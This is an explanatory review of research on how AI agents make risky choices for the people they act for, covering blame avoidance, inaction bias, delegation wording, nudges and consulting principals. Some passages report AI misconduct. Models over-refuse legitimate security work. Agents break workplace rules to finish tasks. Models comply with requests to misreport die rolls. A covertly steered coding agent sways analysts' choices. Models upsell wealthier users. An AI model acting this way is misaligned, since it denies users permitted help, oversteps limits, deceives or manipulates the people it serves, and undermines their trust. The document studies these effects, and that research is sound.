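Handing a choice back is often correct. Suppose the principal gains 1 point from a good choice, loses 9 from a bad one, and neither gains nor loses if the agent hands the choice back. The agent should then decide only if it is more than 90% sure that its choice is good. If she would lose only 1 point from a bad choice, being more than 50% sure is enough. An agent that is 70% sure should hand the choice back in the first case and decide in the second, whether or not anyone will blame it. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) proposes testing language models on this kind of adjustment and reports that even leading models needed prompts that broke the task into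 steps to handle it well.

Tests also need to separate a preference for the safe option from a preference for inaction. If Kate's money is in cash, an agent that does nothing also keeps it safe. If her money is already in the gamble, the agent has to act to get her the sure 40. An agent that prefers safety would then move the money, and one that prefers inaction would leave it at risk.

### How people avoid and shift blame

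The credit-and-blame account of human choices has only partial support. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* confirmed its prediction about gains, but found no difference between people's choices for others and for themselves over losses. The difference over gains disappeared when both options were risky, as the account predicts, because neither option then offers clear credit. But this may also be because people like to give others something certain.

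Sharing an outcome with someone does not reliably make people more cautious. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, participants chose between a lottery and a safe amount, either for themselves alone or for themselves and a partner. In one study, they chose the lottery less often when the outcome also affected a partner, but a second study, done in a brain scanner, found no difference.

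The evidence that people delegate decisions to avoid blame is stronger. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, divided students in Zurich into groups of four that shared 20 points. A decider could give everyone 5 points, or give herself and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. She could also leave the decision to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. In some groups, one of the other two could then give up a point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

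When nobody could punish, 17% of deciders handed the choice over. When punishment was possible, 56% did. It worked, as the average punishments for an unfair split show:

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the decider delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the decider delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

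The last row comes from a separate version in which deciders could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Deciders in that version lost 4.64 points when they chose the unfair split themselves, so leaving the choice to chance reduced the punishment by about a third. This supports the idea that people get less blame for a bad result when luck played a part. The lighter punishment may also reflect the deciders' intentions, since using the die gave the others a 60% chance of a fair split.

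Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each person's move raised the probability of the unfair result. Based on the choices people made, that probability was 38.9% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the second player's unfair choice raised it to 100%. The player who delegated therefore accounts for 1.1 of the 61.1 percentage points, or about 2%, but received about 25% of the two players' punishment. People who delegate escape most of the blame, but less than this measure implies.

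Avoiding punishment is not quite the same as avoiding blame. The experiment doesn't hold the decider's own payoffs fixed. Deciders who delegated ended up with 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. Someone who cared only about points, and not about what others thought of her, would also have delegated. A language model has no points to lose, so the result gives little reason to expect the same behaviour from it.

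Edelson and colleagues studied a closer case in *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions* (2018). People were more likely to leave a decision about a gamble to their group when the outcome affected everyone than when it affected only them. The researchers call this *responsibility aversion* and attribute it to people wanting to be more certain of the best choice before making it for others. That is closer to the innocent explanation for handing a choice back than to a fear of blame.

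Sharing a decision can also lead people to take more risk. According to *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality*, people feel less responsible when they act in a group than alone, and earlier research found that groups tend to make riskier choices. If models behaved the same way, several agents managing a fund together might take more risk than one agent.

### Delegating to a machine

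People may also escape blame by delegating to machines. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 people in Germany solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether a third person's bonus would depend on her own answers or on those of a delegate, which was another participant in some cases and an algorithm in others. The algorithm was programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The third person could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4, depending on whether the decider had delegated and whether the answer was right.

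When the answer was wrong, deciders who had relied on their own work received an average of €0.85, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30 (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made almost no difference (€0.83, compared with €0.73 for deciders who relied on their own work). Feier and colleagues did not test whether delegating to a machine helped more than delegating to a person. The two benefits differ by only about 35 cents, and the standard deviations were more than €2. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that delegating to a machine reduces blame more than delegating to a person does.

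Participants did not seem to exploit the difference. Delegation rates were 56% to the machine and 46% to a person, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and people mostly delegated when they thought they had made many mistakes themselves. If the result holds up, it concerns the principal's incentives more than the agent's. For example, a trustee who expects complaints about a risky investment might let an AI agent choose it.

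### Agents that share a risk and divide the blame

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied how agents assign blame after taking a risk together. They gave 800 agents, all running on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, a task that 764 people had already completed. A player looks for food at one of nine locations. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and the rewards keep rising to 81 points at location 9. A predator is more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and an attack takes away 10 points. Players know the rewards but have to learn the chance of an attack from experience.

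After 120 rounds alone, each agent played 60 rounds with a partner. Each predicted the other's choice and then chose a location. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices, rounded up, and both received the full reward or loss. Each agent then stated how much of the credit or blame it deserved, on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all its own). Because every agent shared in the outcome, none was acting as a proxy for a principal.

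A sentence or two in the prompt gave each agent an attitude to risk. The prompt for the "risky" agents said that they leaned toward the bolder option. The prompt for the "averse" agents said that the best choice has the highest average payoff and that they should weigh gains and losses evenly, which describes risk neutrality. The averse agents still played cautiously, with an average location of 3.1, compared with 7.2 for the risky agents. Okada and colleagues had tried prompts that recommended avoiding risk, but agents with those prompts never left location 1.

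Agents moved toward their partners, as people did, but among agents the more cautious partner moved farther (0.67 locations, versus 0.36 for the bolder one). Among people, the bolder partner moved farther (0.54 versus 0.34). People also adjusted more than agents to the current distance between partners, and they responded to their partner's last move, which agents did not detectably do.

Okada and colleagues measured how much a player cared about the partner's preference by fitting a model with a weight between −1 and 1. A player with a weight of 1 goes wherever she expects her partner to go, and one with a weight of 0 ignores the partner. A player with a negative weight moves away from her partner's expected choice to cancel out the partner's influence. For example, if she wants to end up at location 5 and expects her partner to choose 3, she can choose 7.

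| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on the partner | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Share of players with a weight of zero or below | 22% | 42% |
| Credit claimed after gains minus blame accepted after losses | 0.081 | 0.031 |
| Extra credit claimed for each location riskier than the partner's | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Extra blame accepted for each location riskier than the partner's | 0.066 | 0.036 |

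Both people and agents took more credit for gains than blame for losses, but the difference was smaller for agents. Both also accepted more of the blame when they had taken more risk than their partners. For people, this link between risk and responsibility was stronger after losses than after gains, but the reverse was true for agents.

Among people, the self-serving pattern came mainly from the more cautious partner, who claimed 47% of the credit for a gain but accepted only 30% of the blame for a loss. Among agents, it came from the bolder partner, who claimed 66% of the credit and accepted 57% of the blame. The more cautious agent took 43% of both. The agents answered 0.5 in 74% of rounds and never took all the credit or blame, so their smaller bias may partly reflect a habit of choosing the middle answer.

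People who gave their partner's preference more weight were also less self-serving when they assigned credit and blame (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation for agents was −0.15. After Okada and colleagues controlled for the distance between partners, the correlation was −0.13 for people and −0.04 for agents, which is indistinguishable from zero. How an agent assigned credit and blame therefore gave almost no information about how far it would compromise. It is less certain that people and agents differ in this respect, because one statistical comparison between them was significant and another narrowly missed significance.

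None of this shows that agents avoid blame. The instructions said that the partner would never see the ratings, so accepting less responsibility could not protect an agent from anyone's blame. Okada and colleagues also did not run a version in which nobody assigned blame, so their results don't show whether the prospect of being rated changed the agents' choices.

As a rough check, another 100 agents played without an assigned attitude to risk. Their average choice fell from 4.26 when playing alone to 4.01 with a partner. The midpoint of the partners' choices was then rounded up, which brought the average to 4.19, and predators caught the pairs about as often as they caught agents playing alone. The agents may have chosen lower numbers to allow for the rounding, rather than out of extra caution.

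### A bias toward inaction

The evidence that models prefer inaction comes mostly from moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first of its four studies, 285 people and the models responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. The models recommended inaction more often than the participants did, even when acting would have helped more people.

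Some questions described the same choice in two ways. For example, if a person hates her job but the job helps many people, the question can be whether she should quit or whether she should stay. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. An agent with this bias might keep a fund's current investments whether they were safe or risky.

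Cheung and colleagues also found that models tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. Rewording questions based on everyday conflicts from an online forum so that "yes" meant the opposite changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Someone who asks an agent whether to sell a share, and then whether to keep it, could get the answer "no" both times.

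Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) repeated the inaction test in *OMIT the Action*, using eight models and 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times neither asks nor objects, so the deer suffers in the first version and dies in the second. Such a model seems to prefer inaction whatever happens to the deer. A model that answers "yes" both times prefers action, and one that gives different answers shows a consistent view about whether the deer should be put down.

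| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Random answers would produce inaction both times in a quarter of the pairs and action both times in another quarter, so the difference between the first two columns is more informative than the first column alone. That difference shows a bias toward inaction in seven of the eight models and toward action in Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each family with two sizes, the larger model chose inaction less often. The two Qwen3.5 models are the newest of the eight, and both still show the bias toward inaction.

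These rates overstate how often models would favour inaction in ordinary decisions. Lee and colleagues picked scenarios where a language model gave conflicting answers when playing different moral philosophers, because they expected hard cases to bring out the bias. The average rate of inaction was about 30% in the chosen scenarios and 12% in the rest.

A more basic problem with the test is that inaction is also always the "no" answer, so a model that said "no" to everything would appear completely biased toward inaction. Cheung and colleagues found that models lean toward "no" anyway, so some of the bias in the table may come from a preference for the word rather than for inaction. Reversing some questions so that "yes" meant doing nothing would separate these two effects. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabelling the options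 from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' moral judgements.

These experiments did not vary who would be held responsible for the result. People often judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, so doing nothing may well reduce blame. But a model's preference for inaction does not show that it is trying to reduce blame.

### Telling an agent that it is responsible

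No published experiment appears to keep a gamble the same and change only whether the agent must answer for the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, put models in simulated workplaces where they could obey the rules or break them to get a task done. Most of the models broke the rules more than 65% of the time, and without external feedback the rate rose to 98.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate accountability, because feedback also tells a model what its actions have done. An experimenter could keep the feedback the same and tell the model that it will bear the responsibility, but if it then broke fewer rules, the added sentence might only have reminded it that the rules matter. The choice would also still be between permitted and harmful actions, not between a sure amount and a gamble.

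A prompt can also tell an agent to avoid blame. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), on teams of AI agents that make clinical decisions, includes a character description for a "blame-averse director". The director fears complaints more than it wants the best result, thinks first about who will be held responsible, and likes to spread responsibility for a decision across many people. An experimenter could use a similar description to check whether a test detects blame avoidance. If such an agent did not take the sure 40 more often when Nate would receive a record, the test would probably miss blame avoidance in ordinary agents too.

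### A motive, a copied pattern or trained caution

If an agent passed the test by taking the sure 40 for Nate only when he could hold it responsible, there would still be three possible explanations. Avoiding blame might be one of the agent's goals, meaning that it would look for whatever action achieved it. The agent might be copying how people in its training text behave when others are watching. Or its developers might have trained it to be careful in situations that sound risky or official.

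Some evidence suggests that models learn patterns of blame from people. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models share a bias toward blaming driverless cars. A model that has learned whom people blame could also have learned how people avoid blame. But judging others is a different task from choosing, and in Okada and colleagues' experiment, agents' judgements about responsibility had little connection with their own choices.

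The evidence that caution comes from training is stronger, at least for inaction. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version trained to be a chatbot had strong biases toward inaction and toward answering "no". The version that had only learned from text had neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. If models had copied the bias from human text, it should have appeared before the chatbot training. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and a model without chatbot training may not follow the question well enough to show a bias it has learned.

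Developers could produce such caution unintentionally. If the people who rate a model's answers notice harmful actions more readily than the losses from doing nothing, training will reward inaction. In a sense, the model has then learned to avoid the raters' blame, but it doesn't necessarily consider blame when it makes later choices.

Refusals show how crude trained caution can be. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a competition in which people defended computer systems with help from language models. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, though all were legitimate. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% for similar requests without them. The words mattered even when users said they had permission. An agent concerned about blame should pay attention to permission, because it moves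 responsibility to the person who gave it. The models may have doubted the users' claims, but that would not explain why the wording made so much difference.

The order in which a model reasons and answers also affects its choice. Lee and colleagues found that models chose inaction less often, on average, when they reasoned or stated a moral principle before answering. They chose it more often when they gave a tentative answer, argued against it and then answered again. This looks more like defending a hasty "no" than planning to escape blame. But reasoning first also made models more likely to choose action both times, so it did not simply remove the bias.

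Several changes to the experiment with Nate would help to separate the explanations:

| Change | If avoiding blame is a goal | If the agent copies people | If the caution comes from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate complains about missed gains, not losses | Gambles more | Gambles more if people usually do in such cases | Still takes the 40 |
| An invented rule decides who is responsible | Follows the rule | Probably ignores it | Ignores it |
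| The model has had no chatbot training | No clear prediction | Already takes the 40 more often when Nate can hold it responsible | Shows no such difference |
| The prompt avoids alarming or official words | Still responds to who is responsible | Still responds if the situation is familiar | Responds less |

An invented rule might make the agent responsible for choices recorded on blue forms and the payments team responsible for those on green forms. Human text contains no pattern of choosing safer options on blue forms, so an agent that did so would have to be working out who was responsible. A capable model might still apply a human pattern of avoiding blame to the new rule, so this result would not prove that the agent had a goal of its own.

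A stricter test would block one way of avoiding blame, because an agent trying to avoid blame should then look for another. Bartling and Fischbacher's deciders switched methods in this way. When they faced punishment, 63% chose the fair split if they could not delegate, but if they could, only 28% chose it themselves and 56% handed the decision over. An experimenter could let an agent hand the choice back to Nate in one version and not in another. Suppose the agent handed it back whenever it could and otherwise took the sure 40, but did neither when nobody could hold it responsible. A fixed habit of caution would not explain this pattern well.

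## How the wording of a delegation changes the choice

An agent can hand a choice back to Nate only if its instructions allow it. *Delegation framing* is the wording that specifies whom an agent decides for and what it may decide itself. The wording can set a goal, name the beneficiaries, and specify who resolves conflicts between them. It can also direct the agent either to predict what people would choose or to choose what serves them best.

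### Four prompts for one gamble

Suppose an agent has to choose for a new client between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. It estimates a 60% chance that her certainty equivalent for the gamble is 42 and a 40% chance that it is 15. The fourth prompt below uses the same gamble for Ana, Ben and Cara, whose certainty equivalents are 44, 42 and 15.

| Prompt | What the agent has to estimate or maximise | Answer |
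|---|---|---|
| "Say which option this client would choose." | The probability that she would choose each option | Gamble |
| "Choose the option that is better for this client." | What each option is worth to her | Sure 40 |
| "Make this client as much money as you can." | The average payoff | Gamble |
| "Choose for Ana, Ben and Cara, who will all get the same result. If they disagree, settle it in a reasonable way." | A combined score, under a rule that the agent picks | Depends on the rule |

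A prediction only has to be right as often as possible, so the agent should answer that the client would gamble. Choosing well for her also depends on how much a mistake would cost. Compared with the sure 40, the gamble is worth 2 more to her if her certainty equivalent is 42 and 25 less if it is 15. On average, gambling would cost her

0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 2 = 8.8

The agent can therefore predict that she would gamble and still take the 40 for her without contradicting itself. This assumes that her own valuation determines what is better for her, which isn't stated in the second prompt.

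The third prompt makes her certainty equivalent irrelevant. It is also ambiguous, because "as much money as you can" could mean the highest average payoff or the highest possible one. Both readings favour the gamble here, but they would differ if the alternative to the sure 40 were a 1% chance of 1,000, which has an expected value of only 10. Under the fourth prompt, a majority vote favours the gamble, but the average certainty equivalent favours the sure 40.

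Hua and Innes (2025), in *AI as an Agent*, registered a trial that will compare some of these wordings directly. ChatGPT 5 will act for one of two people whose payoffs depend on its choice. They will vary how far its stated goal includes the other person's interests, whether the people affected can observe its choice, and whether it decides or only advises. They plan to collect 2,000 to 3,000 responses by February 2027. The example in their registration is about dividing money fairly, so the trial may not show how the wordings affect risk taking.

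### Who may settle a disagreement

Du tested the part of a delegation that says who resolves a conflict. Each case had two people, five options and a rating of every option by each person. In one case, the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

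Option C has the highest total. Option D is best for whichever person is less satisfied, since nobody rates it below 4. Du used 1,200 cases in which these two rules led to different choices and 800 control cases in which they led to the same one. Half of the 2,000 cases used random ratings, and the other half used film ratings from the MovieLens database.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each saw all 2,000 cases with three different wordings, which produced 18,000 responses. In one wording, the user asked for a joint recommendation and did not say how to combine the ratings. In another, she said that the model should not decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and that it should consult her if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, she let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation. When the two rules disagreed,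 the models committed to one option in the following share of cases:

| Model | Nothing said about the rule | User keeps the decision | Model may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% |

The middle column is less impressive than it looks because the prompt told the models to ask. They can follow that instruction, but the first column shows that they rarely ask without it. When they followed it, they nearly always did so helpfully, explaining which option each approach would favour and asking the user which approach she wanted.

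The control cases show how well the models judged when a question was necessary. When both people had the same favourite, there was nothing to trade off. Even when told to consult the user, GPT-5.6 Sol made a recommendation in all of these cases, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%. When the two people had different favourites but both rules picked the same option, GPT-5.6 Sol made a recommendation in 1% of cases, Qwen in 20.3% and Claude in 65.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol was not necessarily wrong to ask, because another reasonable rule might have picked a different option.

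### What the models did with the authority

The models did not all follow the same rule when they were free to choose one. Du compared responses to two prompts, one that said nothing about the rule and one that let the model choose it. The comparison covers the cases in which, under both prompts, a model picked either the option with the highest total or the option that was better for the less satisfied person. The table shows how often it picked the option with the highest total.

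| Model | Random ratings: nothing said | Random ratings: model may decide | Film ratings: nothing said | Film ratings: model may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 81.7% | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.1% | 53.5% | 26.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 58.9% | 81.3% | 60.9% | 85.9% |

Claude and Qwen chose the option with the highest total more often when they had permission to decide. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it less often with random ratings and showed no reliable change with film ratings. Two people who delegate a decision to Qwen will therefore usually get the option with the highest total. If their ratings resembled the film ratings, they would get a different kind of compromise more often from Claude than from Qwen.

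When Du told the models which rule to use, they picked the correct option in all 1,500 trials, so poor arithmetic does not explain these differences. The prompt that gave the models permission to decide also asked for an explanation, so permission may not be the only cause of the shifts. A model that has to explain its choice may choose a rule that is easy to defend. That could account for the shifts in Claude and Qwen, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol's shift in the other direction.

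In a separate test with 250 cases, repeating exactly the same prompt changed the chosen option 8% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. Describing the options as restaurants or trips raised the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen to between 14% and 18%. Such random variation cannot explain a shift of more than 20 percentage points across hundreds of cases, but it means that the same two people might get a different answer if they asked again.

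None of Du's options involved risk. The experiment could add risk by having models choose between the shared gamble and the sure 40 for each of the two earlier groups (Ana, Ben and Cara; Dev, Eli and Fay).

### Defaults and suggestions around the options

A principal writes the delegation, but other people often write the page where the agent chooses. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, measured how much labels on such a page affect 14 language models. They used a game that people had already played, in which a table shows several baskets of prizes but hides the number of each prize. Players can pay to uncover individual numbers before they pick a basket, and they earn the value of its prizes minus what they paid.

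In some rounds, the game offered one basket as the default. People chose that basket 88% of the time when it was the default and 51% of the time when it wasn't. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose it every time it was the default. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ reliably from people.

Accepting every default was a good policy in this game. The default was the basket with the most prizes, whatever they were worth, so it was usually better than a random basket. In the preprint of *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), the four models that always accepted the default earned about 180 points a round, compared with 175 for people. An agent's acceptance rate alone therefore does not show that it is choosing badly.

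Suggestions are a better test because the game recommended baskets at random. A suggestion was worth the same whether it appeared before or after the player had chosen. People took 35% of the early suggestions and 25% of the late ones. Eight models took early suggestions significantly more often than people did, and many took between 42% and 77% of the late ones, though o3 Mini took only 7%. People earned about as much with suggestions as without them, while most of the models earned less than people.

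GPT-5 followed defaults and early suggestions less often when it reasoned more. It took the default 99% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, but at the medium setting it took the default less often than people did. It accepted 64% of early suggestions at the lowest setting and 60% at the next setting up. A principal who chooses a cheaper setting with less reasoning may get an agent that relies more on what the page recommends.

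The value of the prizes determined which basket was best, so the players did not have to consider anyone's attitude to risk. Cherep and colleagues also did not test whether a clear instruction from a principal would override a label. Suppose Kate tells her agent to be careful with her savings, and a broker's website offers the gamble on 100 or nothing as the default. An agent that accepts every default would take the gamble, and Kate might never learn that the website had influenced the choice.

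Information about the principal can also change an agent's choice even when her request stays the same. According to Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*, 8 of 13 models systematically chose more expensive flights, insurance or courses for wealthier fictional users.

### Vague goals and dishonest principals

Delegation also affects the people who do the delegating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. They instructed the program by writing a rule for each number, choosing one of three sets of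 example reports to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The approximate results were the same in two experiments:

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | 75% |
| By choosing training examples | 50% |
| By setting a goal | 15% |

These figures describe what people asked for, since the programs only carried out their instructions. Köbis and colleagues think people find it easier to request cheating when they don't have to spell it out. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to admit to herself that she is asking for a false report, while someone who asks for profit can leave the details to the machine.

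The number of settings may explain part of the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accurate end counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, but setting the dial carelessly would have raised the reported numbers too.

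In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. They said about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this task and a similar one about tax, even though they earned more by complying.

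The wording of a prohibition greatly affected how much the models cheated. After a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, three of the four models still cheated in most cases. The most effective addition was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's instructions. A developer would have to write a separate ban for each task, and newer models may respond differently.

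Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments using risk instead of dishonesty. A trustee who would hesitate to write "put the whole fund into one gamble" might find it easier to write "aim for the highest return", especially if the money belongs to someone else. But taking a risk is often legitimate, so people may have less reason to be vague about it than about dishonesty.

### Delegates in a game with a shared risk

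Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied people who each sent their own agent into a game with a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

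If all six contribute their fair share, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40, for an expected value of 4. Reaching the target is better for the group, but each player would like the others to pay for it.

The agents were simple programs rather than language models. Some participants picked one of five programs, including one that always contributed 2 and one that contributed only if the others had given enough. Other participants set the rules themselves. Neither group could change anything once the game started.

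| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Programs that people picked | 13 of 15 |
| Programs that people configured | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 |

With so few groups, the higher success rates with programs could easily be due to chance. Two more successes would have raised the rate for groups without programs from 67% to 83%. Participants chose generous programs more often than a model based on people's usual play predicted, and they less often chose a program that never contributed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that choosing a program in advance commits people to a plan and keeps them from reacting angrily to players who contribute little. However, payoffs varied more when programs played, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

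*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a disadvantage of such commitments. It used 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% chance of losing everything if a group missed the target. If everyone contributes a fair share, each player again keeps a sure 20, but if nobody contributes, each now has an even chance of keeping 40 or nothing. Both options have the same expected value, so a risk-averse group should try to reach the target and a risk-seeking one should not.

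When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 units a round, groups that used programs paid more into the fund but did not reach the target more often. When players could also contribute 1 or 3 units, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of those that used programs. Many of the groups that used programs missed the target by a small amount. A person who saw that the fund was slightly short could contribute more in the last round, while a program could do so only if its owner had planned for it.

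Each participant in these games had their own agent and a share in the outcome, so neither study shows how one agent would choose for several principals. But they suggest that an instruction people cannot revise can fail even when they mean well.

### Whether an agent should ask first

Asking the principals gives them that chance, but it delays the choice and interrupts them. If the agent takes the sure 40 for the new client from the four prompts without asking, there is a 60% chance that she would have valued the gamble at 2 more, so she loses 1.2 on average. Asking is worthwhile only if the delay and interruption are a smaller loss to her than that. If the sure amount is 30, the agent should gamble unless it asks, and there is a 40% chance that gambling leaves her 15 worse off. Her answer is then worth 6 on average. Even so, asking before every choice would remove much of the benefit of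 having an agent.

Questions to a group are harder because the principals may disagree about the rule as well as the gamble. If the agent tells Ana, Ben and Cara that a majority vote leads to the gamble and an average leads to the sure 40, Ana and Ben have a reason to prefer the vote, and Cara the average. Asking about the rule then repeats the original dispute. Du's models explained the result of each approach before asking, which is honest and informative but makes this problem more likely.

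It also matters whom the agent asks. In Du's experiment, only one of the two people was talking to the model. In the case shown earlier, that person rates option D at 4 and option C at 1, so she would benefit from choosing the rule that leads to D, even though the other person rates C at 9. An agent that consults only the person who wrote the prompt lets her settle the conflict in her own favour.

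The way an agent asks can affect the answer too. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 data analysts worked with Claude Code, a programming agent. For each of four choices between reasonable methods, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one method, picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they had already stated a preference and the agent argued for the alternative, they switched in 60% of cases. Only 15% mentioned that their arguments came from the agent.

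The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. An ordinary agent may therefore have less influence. The analysts were also choosing technical methods, and they may have been more willing to defer on those than on their own attitude to risk. Still, if an agent presents the sure 40 as the sensible option and then asks Ana, Ben and Cara to confirm it, it has not really left the choice to them.

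One alternative is to settle in advance whose view counts. *Harness-MU* (2026), a proposed control system for agents with several users, gives each user a fixed level of authority within an organisation and has the agent weigh their preferences accordingly. This avoids delay and deadlock and suits an office where a manager already outranks her staff. It doesn't help three friends with a joint account, because none of them has more authority than the others.

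They could instead agree on a rule when they open the account, before they know which choices will come up. Cara might still insist on a rule that favours caution, since she knows she is more cautious than the others. But she does not know how often she will be in the minority, or whether a future choice will threaten something that matters more to Ana or Ben. All three therefore have more reason to compromise than they would if they were facing a particular gamble.

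Asking is therefore a sensible default when reasonable rules lead to different choices, the stakes justify the delay, and the agent can reach everyone affected. The delegation also needs to specify what happens if those people don't answer in time or can't agree. Otherwise the agent will have to pick a rule itself, or the offer will expire and the principals will keep what they had before.
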